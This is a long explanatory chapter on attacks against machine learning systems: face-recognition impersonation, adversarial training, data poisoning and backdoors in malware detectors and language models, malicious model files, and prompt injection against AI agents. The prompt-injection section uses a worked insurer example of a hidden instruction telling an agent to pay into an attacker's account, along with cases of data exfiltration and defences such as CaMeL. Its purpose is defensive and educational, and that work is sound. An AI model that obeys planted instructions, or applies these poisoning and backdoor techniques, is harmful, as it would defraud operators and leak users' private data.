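Medical images may also be easier to attack than other pictures. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) compared the two and found medical images significantly more vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) summarises the earlier paper's two proposed explanations. The first is that medical images contain a lot of complex fine detail, which can make a model's loss react sharply to small changes. The second is that developers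 tend to adapt networks designed for everyday photographs, which may have far more parameters than the medical task needs.

The 2025 paper is about systems that question patients, and it checks altered answers against medical constraints, which makes S smaller. Almost any combination of pixel values is a possible picture, but a questionnaire that describes a pregnant four-year-old is obviously false. These experiments show that a clinic with a motive for such fraud would not find the technique an obstacle, but they don't show that anyone has committed it.

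### Passing for somebody else

A face recognition system compares two pictures by using a model to turn each face into a *template*, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures of the same person. The system accepts the pair if the similarity between the templates is above a threshold. Operators choose the threshold by its *false match rate*, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.

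Amazon's Rekognition gives each comparison of two faces a confidence score from 0 to 100. The default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) attacked it with the threshold set to 99. Their attacker has no picture of the victim, but can submit 100 faces and see how closely each one matches the face on file. Each score gives an approximate linear equation for the victim's template, much as each score from the three-feature malware classifier gave an equation for its weights. The attacker does not know Amazon's templates, but can use a public model's because the distance between any two faces is nearly the same in different well-trained models. Another model then generates a face to fit the estimated template.

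On a standard collection of photographs, 92.8% of these faces passed, although to a person they look unlike the victims. When the researchers repeated an earlier version of the attack, its success rate was only 0.33%. Choosing the 100 faces to cover the main ways in which faces differ raised the rate to 46.7%, and most of the remaining gain came from a more accurate model for drawing the face.

The researchers sent their files directly to Amazon's service, but an identity check at an airport or in a banking app uses a camera and may also test whether a live person is in front of it. The check does not need to show the user a score, so hiding the score is an easy defence, although Kim and colleagues note that insiders could still read it.

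*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded. For at most $100, the attacker uses the same commercial service as the target to construct a set of faces that together match as many people as possible. With 5 to 30 attempts, these faces succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as ordinary strangers' faces. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, thirty strangers' faces would succeed about 0.03% of the time, so the attack would still succeed less than 0.3% of the time. Those odds are useless against a chosen victim, but they could be useful to a criminal who can try many thousands of accounts.

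A live camera check does not help if the picture on file has been doctored. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) made false profile pictures from their own selfies and registered them with a popular dating app. The app compared each picture with the live person and awarded a verification badge, even when the two differed in something as obvious as gender. This is better evidence of practical danger than the Amazon test, because the fakes passed the complete check of a working service. The researchers name romance scams as a likely use.

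### Training on the attack

The main defence, *adversarial training*, makes the attack part of the training. For each example, the procedure looks for the most damaging change within S, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example. With θ for the weights and L for the loss, the aim is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over d ∈ S of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

The linear model shows why this lowers accuracy. The worst change moves its score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training pushes that sum down, partly by giving up features that each help only a little. Without those features, the model makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

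For a neural network, developers usually approximate the worst change with ten gradient steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each training step then takes nine times as much computation.

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", and allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of four attacks. Its top-ranked model comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. A 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reports higher robust accuracy with a different type of network.

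| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Even the best of these models fails on a quarter of the pictures under attack, and the true failure rate may be higher. Wu and colleagues' result comes from the standard attacks. Another model on RobustBench's list scored 75.28% on those attacks but 73.10% on one tailored to its design.

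The loss of ordinary accuracy looks small or even absent in the table because the undefended model there is only modestly accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended ones of the same or a closely related design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The best undefended model classifies 99.5% of CIFAR-10 correctly, while the ten most robust models average 93.65%. Those ten therefore make about thirteen times as many mistakes on pictures that nobody has tampered with, which is a serious drawback for a hospital or carmaker that rarely faces an attacker.

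Bartoldson and colleagues predict that more computing power will not close the gap, because robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the models and training sets become. In a small trial, people also got about 10% of the attacked pictures wrong, because the changes had made some of them look like something else. To score perfectly, a model would have to give those pictures their original labels, which no longer fit.

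Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A sticker alters a few pixels by far more than 8/255, and the faces that fooled Rekognition are new pictures, with no small d. Kim and colleagues had more success against those faces with a different training method, which keeps a face model accurate at stricter thresholds. It cut the attack's success rate to 0.13%, compared with 85% to 89% for two other public models of the same network type. But they did not adapt the attack to the new defence, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that researchers have often tested published defences only against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences.

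## Corrupted training data and tampered models

In poisoning, the attacker plants a weakness in the model through its training data, rather than searching a finished model for errors as in evasion. The attacker must act before the model exists, perhaps months before the weakness is of any use, and can't be sure the corrupted data will end up in the training set.

### Damage, a chosen error or a backdoor

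Some attackers poison training data to make a model worse overall. Thousands of wrongly labelled files could do this to a malware detector, but the company would probably notice when the new version failed its tests. Other attackers want one particular mistake, such as a "harmless" verdict on a program they are about to release. They need to have that program ready when they prepare the poison, and the poison doesn't help with the next program they write. A backdoor avoids this limitation because the attacker gets the model to associate a *trigger* with a chosen verdict, and can later add the trigger to any program.

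Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, define the ideal backdoor by comparing two detectors. Let f be the detector that clean data would have produced and f_b the backdoored one. Then

f_b(x) = f(x) for every ordinary file x

f_b(x′) = "harmless" for every malicious file x′ that carries the trigger

The more closely the attacker meets the first condition, the less the owner can learn from testing the detector on ordinary files.

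### A backdoor made of 500 files

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest kinds of classifier, compares how common each file property is among harmless and malicious training files. It then multiplies the ratios together. It is called naive because it treats the properties as independent of one another.

Suppose a company trains such a detector on 50,000 malicious files and 50,000 files labelled harmless. An attacker has planted 500 of the harmless ones. They are ordinary working programs, except that each has a property found nowhere else in the collection, say an odd name for one of its internal sections. No malicious file has this name, so simple counting would put its frequency among malware at zero, and a single zero would cancel all the other evidence about a file. Programmers therefore usually apply *add-one smoothing*, which pretends that each class contains one more file with the property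 and one more without it:

P(name | harmless) = (500 + 1) / (50,000 + 2) ≈ 0.01002

P(name | malicious) = (0 + 1) / (50,000 + 2) ≈ 0.00002

The first figure is 501 times the second, so the odd name multiplies the odds that a program is harmless by about 500. If a malicious program's other properties put the odds at 100 to 1 that it is malware, the name shifts them to about 5 to 1 that it is harmless. A program whose other properties put the odds of malware at 10,000 to 1 would still be caught. But the attacker could have given the planted files three odd properties. Naive Bayes would treat these as independent evidence and multiply the odds by 501 three times, or by about 126 million in total.

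Clean files hardly notice any difference in treatment. Since 1% of the harmless training files have the odd name, its absence now counts very slightly against a file:

(49,501 / 50,002) / (50,001 / 50,002) ≈ 0.99

A file that the detector would have rated 50% likely to be malicious is now rated 50.25%. Only files that were already very close to the threshold can be classified differently.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because it measures accuracy on files like those in the collection. If the test files come from a clean source, none of them has the odd name. If the company sets aside a random tenth of its own collection, the test will include about 50 planted files, which the detector correctly labels harmless. To expose the backdoor, a tester would have to add the odd name to malicious files.

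More clean data would not help much either. With *k* planted files and two classes of equal size *n*, the ratio is

[(k + 1) / (n + 2)] / [1 / (n + 2)] = k + 1

and *n* drops out. The 500 files would have the same effect in a collection a hundred times as large, provided that the name remained unique to them. Files without the name contain no evidence about what it means.

### Language models and the number of documents

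Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that a poisoner needed a certain percentage of this text, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

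They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models got more text, up to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of gibberish. A successfully backdoored model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

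The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Tests that adapted finished models with further training gave a similar result. In one, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

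Naive Bayes offers a possible explanation, since a trigger that occurs nowhere else has no clean examples to counteract it, though neural networks don't work by counting. The backdoors in these experiments were also far from usable attacks. They made models produce gibberish, which is of little value to most criminals. Developers also train a language model further before release, to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive that training. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened it.

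### False medical facts

A poisoner who wants to spread a false belief doesn't need a trigger, because the lie should appear whenever somebody asks about the subject. Alber and colleagues at New York University tested this on medical information in a *Nature Medicine* study published in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they took The Pile, a public collection of training text, and picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write false articles and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material in one field with them. Models trained on the altered data gave more harmful answers about the targeted topics and about other medical subjects.

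The researchers then tested a smaller amount of misinformation. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes their paper, which reports that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. One likely reason is that a model can pick the right answer on an exam and still repeat a false claim when it writes freely.

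An increase of 4.8% is a much weaker effect than a backdoor that works nearly every time. This is because the training data includes many true claims about vaccines that counteract the false ones, but nothing that counteracts a made-up trigger phrase. For the same reason, the share of poisoned text may matter more here than the number of documents. Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. That is twenty times as many articles for twenty times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the attack's effect depends on the share. Even so, they put the cost at less than $100, which would not deter anyone.

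Getting the articles into the training data is the harder part. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes how an attacker could hide them in web pages as text invisible to visitors but picked up by the programs that collect training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that about 27% of the medical concepts in the collection came from unmoderated web sources.

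As a defence, Alber and colleagues built a program that compares the medical statements in a model's answers with a database of established relations, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The method works however the errors got into the model, but it assumes that the database is correct, is up to date and covers the claim. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools which look up documents while in use, prompt injection is often a more pressing danger than poisoning. It may also be quicker, since a false article in the training data has no effect until somebody trains a new model on it.

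### Why malware detectors are exposed

Malware detectors learn from files that anyone may submit. As Severi and colleagues explain, a security company may need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files, and harmless programs are especially hard to cover because they vary so much. Companies therefore get files from platforms where the public uploads suspicious programs. The platforms label each file by running several antivirus products on it, so an attacker can choose which files to upload but not how they are labelled.

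An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the labels. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them, and antivirus products correctly label them harmless. Once a company has trained a detector on these programs, the attacker puts the same trigger into malware to make the detector classify it as harmless. Earlier researchers used the reverse of this trick against systems that generated signatures for worms. They added irrelevant features to malicious samples so that the systems would rely on those features, then left them out of the real attack.

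Severi and colleagues tested the method on EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 labelled training files and 2,351 features per file. They estimated how strongly each feature affected the detector's verdict and built triggers from influential ones. Planting 6,000 files, or 1% of the training set, with an eight-feature trigger cut the detection rate on malware with the trigger from 100% to below 3% on average. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. A tester guessing at such a trigger would face more than 10²² possible sets of eight features, even before considering their values.

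That attacker could set the features to any values found in harmless files, which is often impossible in a real program. When the attack was limited to 17 features that a tool could change in actual Windows files, the detection rate fell only to about 56%. The changes also broke some of the malicious programs, leaving 61% to 66% of those that received the trigger still working as malware. A criminal would have to test each program but could discard the ones that failed.

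As a defence, the team used a program that looks for files unlike the rest. It removed all 6,000 planted files, along with about 11,500 genuine ones, and the detection rate recovered to 99%. But this worked only when the program compared the 32 most influential features. When it compared all the features, it found about 1% of the planted files. The defence therefore depends on the defender guessing which features the attacker used. It also depends on the planted files standing out. When the attacker used a trigger made of values that often occur together in harmless programs, the defence found only 204 of the 6,000 planted files, but that trigger was also much less effective, and the model still detected 83% of the malware.

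Another approach, first developed for network traffic, trains many small models on separate portions of the data and lets them vote. Suppose the company in the naive Bayes example divides its files by upload date into 50 portions. If the attacker uploaded all 500 files in one week, the files affect only one or two of the small models, and the rest outvote them. The defence assumes that the attacker uploads the files over a short period. If the attacker spread the uploads over a year, every model learns a weaker form of the backdoor.

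### When the labels are wrong

The labels in training data are also a weakness, because the products that supply them can be fooled. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to alter real malware so that it looked harmless to one detector, then added some of the altered files, labelled as harmless, to a second detector's training data. The share of altered malware that got past the second detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8% when the mislabelled files made up 0.5% of its training data.

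The usual test did not detect the poisoning. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.9960 both before and after, on test files that did not include the altered malware. When the researchers labelled the altered files correctly, training on them made the detector better at catching similar files, as in adversarial training.

The jump to 92.8% is close to a worst case. It assumes that every altered file fools the labelling product, but most of the leading antivirus products in the study resisted the alterations fairly well. The training data were also unusually uniform. They covered only 17 malware families, and an unpoisoned detector trained on them recognised just 27.5% of the malware in a more varied collection. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the varied collection, the altered malware already got past the unpoisoned detector 72.9% of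 the time, so poisoning had less room to raise that rate. In this second experiment, training on the altered files still helped the detector more than it harmed it when a fifth of them were mislabelled.

Training data can be poisoned unintentionally in this way. Criminals who alter a program to evade antivirus products may also cause it to be mislabelled in future training data, because those products supply the labels. Companies can recheck old labels before retraining, on the assumption that the products can now detect the file. Rechecking does not stop Severi and colleagues' attack, in which every label is correct.

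### Tampered models

Many developers download a trained model instead of training their own, which gives attackers a chance to alter the model directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a language model's weights planted false biomedical facts while leaving its performance on other medical tasks intact. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The attacker needs no access to the training data but must persuade people to use the altered copy.

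Attackers can also exploit compression. Developers often round a model's weights so that it will run on a phone or another small device. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites research in which this rounding triggers unwanted behaviour. The full-size model passes its tests, and the behaviour appears only in the compressed version.

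Most documented crimes have been simpler. Criminals have used models to deliver ordinary malware, and some file formats make this easy. The programming language Python can save data in a format called *pickle*, which stores a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions, including ones that download and start a program. Loading the file runs the instructions, so the malware can run before the model processes any input. PyTorch, a major machine learning library, has long used pickle for its model files.

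Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, scans uploads for dangerous pickle files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models there that the scanner had not flagged. The files contained code that gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded them. According to Candid.Technology, the scanner relied on a list of known dangerous functions, could not properly read the models' compression format and could not analyse broken files. Python follows a pickle file's instructions as it reads them, so malicious code can run before Python reaches the broken part. CNCF's *nullifAI* records that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and that the scanner's developers improved it to handle broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than a real campaign.

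Similar files kept appearing. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that was presented as a language model but contained no weights. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and no scanner on the site had flagged it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which model files searched the computer for sensitive data when loaded. The site's scanners had marked these files unsafe, but people could still download them.

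The largest of these cases relied on a script instead of pickle. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Somebody then published a copy under a similar name, with almost the same description and an added script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports more than 200,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably much lower, because the malware was installed only if somebody ran the script on a Windows computer.

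### What each protection assumes

The safest protection against malicious pickle files is a format that cannot contain executable code, such as safetensors, which holds only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. Other protections check where a file came from or what it contains.

| Protection | What it guards against | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A format for weights only | Code hidden in the model file | The user does not run other code supplied with the model |
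| Comparing the file's hash with a published one | Changes made after publication | The attacker cannot change the published hash as well |
| Cryptographic signing by the publisher | Changes to the file and false claims about who made it | The publisher keeps its key secret, and the user knows which publisher to expect |
| Scanning | Known dangerous instructions | The scanner can read whatever the loading software can run |
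| A first trial on an isolated computer | Harm to real systems during the trial | The malicious code acts during the trial |

Safe formats and settings are also much less useful if software still accepts the old ones. Smith and Ingram give the example of Keras, another machine learning library, which added a safe mode to stop model files from running code. To stay compatible with older models, Keras still loaded files from earlier versions in the old, unsafe way, so an attacker could supply a file in the older format.

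The fake Privacy Filter would have defeated several of these protections. A weights-only format would not have stopped the script, and a hash published on the same page would have matched the malicious files. A signature would have helped only users who checked that it belonged to OpenAI. None of the protections in the table, except perhaps a very thorough trial, would reveal a backdoor in the weights. A reputable company that unknowingly trains a model on poisoned documents will still sign the model, and the signature will be valid.

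## Hidden instructions to AI agents that can act

A language model may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, even if its training data is clean and nobody has tampered with its weights. This attack, called prompt injection, matters most for *agents*, which are language models connected to tools such as email, databases and payment systems.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle small claims. The agent reads each claim letter, looks up the customer's file and can approve payments of up to $2,000. One letter describes a burst pipe, but it also contains a sentence below the signature, in white type on a white background, instructing the agent to skip the usual checks and pay $2,000 into a particular account.

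### How a letter can give orders

Before the model produces anything, the insurer's software joins several pieces of text:

1. the operator's rules, for example to check that the policy covers the damage and to pay only into the account on file;
2. the clerk's request to deal with this morning's letter;
3. the letter, followed by whatever the agent retrieves from the customer's file.

The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens. It repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next and adds one to the sequence. When part of its output has a special form, the insurer's software treats that part as a request to use a tool, such as looking up a policy or making a payment, and carries it out. The model processes sentences in the letter the same way as sentences in the rules, and no step checks who wrote them.

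Developers put markers between the pieces of the input and train models to give the operator's rules more weight. But the markers are just more tokens, so they make the right behaviour more likely without enforcing it. The model also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users want it to follow some of them. For example, if a letter asks for a reply by email instead of by post, a good agent will send an email.

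SQL injection, a similar attack on databases through web forms, has a reliable fix. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a gap for the visitor's text, which the database never runs. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why this fix does not work for language models. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. David C, the article's author and a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore expects that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. The article compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the article calls language models "inherently confusable".

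### Injection, evasion and misuse

If the claimant had altered a photograph of the damage so that a model overestimated the repair cost, that would be evasion, because the photograph would mislead the model about the damage without giving it an instruction. The hidden sentence changes how the agent responds to the damage without misrepresenting the damage itself.

Prompt injection also differs from misuse by the user. A clerk who talks the agent into revealing a colleague's medical claim is getting around the operator's rules directly. In the burst-pipe case, the clerk has done nothing wrong and does not know about the instruction. An outsider wrote it and may never have had access to the agent.

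A letter that merely lies about the pipe is ordinary insurance fraud, but a lie can be hard to distinguish from an instruction, as an experiment with medical advice shows. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, running each of 12 medical situations three times per model. In 108 conversations, a program secretly added text to one of the patient's messages. Some of this text steered the model towards a product by referring to the patient's condition, and some presented invented research or guidelines in favour of a dangerous drug.

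The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with the added text (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the 108 conversations with the added text, the unsafe recommendation persisted after the simulated patient asked about safety. The researchers then tested three of the leading models of October 2025 on one case, a pregnant woman with nausea. In 14 of 15 attempts, the models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

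These figures measure how readily the models followed planted text, not how easily an outsider could plant it. In the test of the leading models, the researchers assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser rewrote outgoing messages. An attacker with such code could probably rewrite the model's replies too, and so wouldn't need to manipulate the model. The result is more worrying for systems that look things up in documents, where an attacker may be able to plant text just by sending an email. The invented research also worked partly as false evidence, so a model that could perfectly tell instructions from data might still have relied on it.

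### Outside text, private data and the power to act

How much harm the hidden sentence can do depends on what else the insurer has connected to the agent.

| What the agent can do | What a hidden instruction in a letter could cause |
|---|---|
| Read letters | A misleading summary for the clerk |
| Read letters and customers' files | A summary containing another customer's details, which the attacker cannot see |
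| Read letters and approve payments | Payment of a false claim |
| Read letters and files, approve payments and send email | Payment of a false claim, and theft of other customers' bank and medical details |

An attacker needs all three elements to steal data: text from outside, access to private data and some way to act. Fraud doesn't require access to private data. If an agent handled only the insurer's own records, an outsider would have nowhere to put the instruction. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint likewise rate an assistant that only summarises web pages as low-risk, and one that can send emails or process payments as a high-impact target.

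An agent that can only write text may still be able to send data out, because many programs load pictures from the web automatically. If the agent can put a picture's address in its answer, the address can contain stolen data, and the attacker's server receives that data when the program requests the picture.

### Copilot, Alibaba Cloud and the criminal market

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, had all three elements. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes a flaw found by Aim Security in January 2025. An attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot read the email in the background, searched the user's internal files and hid where the instructions had come from. The user did not have to click anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in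 LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds the last step, in which Copilot encoded the data into a web request that the attacker could observe.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw (CVE-2025-32711). It tried a repair in April and found further problems in May. According to the flaw's entry in GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's database lists it at 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component. The entry lists no known exploitation, and Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected.

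Researchers found a similar weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the stolen data left from the AI service's own servers, so security software on the user's computer might not have detected the theft. OpenAI fixed the weakness in August 2025. Copilot had another serious flaw a year after the first. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how a specially written link could have exposed emails and login codes before Microsoft patched the flaw.

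Hidden instructions can also come from an established company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a developer received error messages from Alibaba's cloud service containing requests for his AI agent to disclose his login name, his internet address, its current task and its instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the messages as a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such requests as prompts. The developer did not supply the data, and there is no evidence that any agent did. He had checked that the connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba's service. A rule of accepting instructions only from known companies would therefore not have helped him, since confirming who wrote a text does not establish that the author may give the agent orders.

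There is much less evidence of successful crime. According to Help Net Security, Google found 32% more malicious injections in an archive of public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025, but no sophisticated campaigns. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Some malware authors now put text in their programs for AI systems that analyze malware to read.

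Criminals have also begun to sell the tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes subscriptions from about $150 a month for programs that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings will then read it. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and has seen little use of them. It suspects that criminals have not switched because deceiving people still works so well. Advertisements are weak evidence that a product works, and Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, but the prices suggest that a buyer would not need much skill.

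### Filters and training

The insurer could scan each letter for hidden instructions before the agent reads it. A filter that looks for known phrases has the same weakness as a malware signature, because an attacker can reword the instructions to avoid a match. In *CT0* (2026), a filter made of fixed patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the test used only two fixed attack texts, and it is easy to write patterns that match known texts. The agent also completed only 18 of its 64 tasks under attack with the filter, compared with 42 without it.

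Other filters use a model to judge the text. One of those in *CT0* cut the number of successful attacks from 16 to 4, but the agent then completed only 13 of 32 ordinary tasks, down from 23. Another cut successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 tasks. Attackers who adapt their text to the defence have defeated many published filters, so results on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of how well a filter will stop new ones.

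Developers can also train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions over anything in a document. Meta's SecAlign, one such model, fell for 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested it on harder, more open-ended tasks, where 9.0% of attacks succeeded and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from about 80% to 53.4%. A criminal can also send many letters with varied wording and needs only one to succeed.

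*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that neither careful prompts nor extra training formally guarantees that an agent will resist hidden instructions. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, which may be enough for an assistant that summarises newsletters, but an agent that can empty an account needs stronger protection.

### Fewer powers

Limits in ordinary software are firmer because they hold whatever the model outputs. If the agent has no connection to the payment system, a letter cannot make it pay. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two developers. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A member of the public may submit a claim but not approve one, so the insurer's agent could fill in the claim form, but a separate program or a person would have to release the money.

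The rule is safe but makes the agent less useful, since the insurer bought it to approve small claims. *The Same Zero* (2026) measured this trade-off on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without any defence, 4.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 86.6% of tasks. A defence that narrowed the agent's choice of tools stopped every attack but cut completion to 25.0%. With a gate that checked each action before it ran, 0.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 79.7% of tasks.

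That gate also shows how such checks fail. All three successful attacks changed the user's password, which the gate did not block. It also checked for recipients in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but the fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". A programmer can fix both gaps, unlike a weakness in a model, but only after noticing them.

Permissions can be too coarse as well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and can therefore be tricked by a hidden instruction into sending private data in a plausible message. The insurer's agent has to write to claimants, so the insurer can't ban email entirely and instead needs a rule about which data the agent may send to whom.

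### Keeping the letter out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, enforces rules of that kind. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design, which would handle the burst-pipe letter as follows.

1. The planning model sees the clerk's request but not the letter. It writes a short program: get the policy number and repair cost from the letter, look up the file, check the cover, and pay the cost into the account on file.
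2. The reading model sees the letter but has no tools. It returns only the policy number and the cost.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the insurer's rules.

The hidden sentence reaches only the reading model, which cannot add a step to the plan. The letter's account number has no effect because the plan takes the account from the customer's file. If the clerk had asked for payment into the account named in the letter, the label would show that the number came from outside, and the interpreter could block the payment.

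The letter can still change the values. The hidden sentence might make the reading model return a cost of $1,900 for a repair that cost $190, and a rule that caps payments at $2,000 would still allow the payment. If its rules are right and its interpreter has no bugs, CaMeL can guarantee that outside text does not choose the actions or send data where the rules forbid it, but it can't guarantee that the letter is accurate.

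Estimates differ on how much CaMeL's protections reduce an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but later tests found a heavy loss. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks when it enforced its rules. These results may understate CaMeL's performance, because both papers propose rival designs and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's software to run the comparison. Still, CaMeL completed fewer than half of the tasks in both tests.

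Most of the loss seems to come from the rules rather than from using two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that its agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with the rules on, and about as many as CaMeL with them off. Another system completed 15 of 21 tasks without similar rules and 8 with them. The insurer would have the same problem, because a rule against paying into accounts named in letters would block the thief as well as a customer who writes to say they have changed banks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found smaller losses with the strongest models, but even a better model could not make a payment that the rules forbid.

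CaMeL fixes its plan before the task begins, so it doesn't suit jobs where the agent has to read before it can know what to do, such as working through a customer's correspondence and sorting out whatever is outstanding. *Kairos* (2026) therefore left it out of a test on open-ended tasks. *Kairos* proposes a system that enforces security where the agent interacts with other systems, and in that test it cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. It hardly affected ordinary work. When an attack was present, however, the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without protection, so an attacker who could no longer steal from an insurer could still delay its claims.

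## How machine learning recognises malicious code

An insurer that has protected its AI agent against hidden instructions still has to keep ordinary malware off its computers. Security products do this partly with classifiers trained on files labelled malicious or harmless, though some files fit neither label.

### The same file in different hands

Whether a program counts as malware depends on what its makers or users intend to do with it. Most of the official definitions NIST has collected also depend on intent, authorisation or both, but a file's bytes don't record either.

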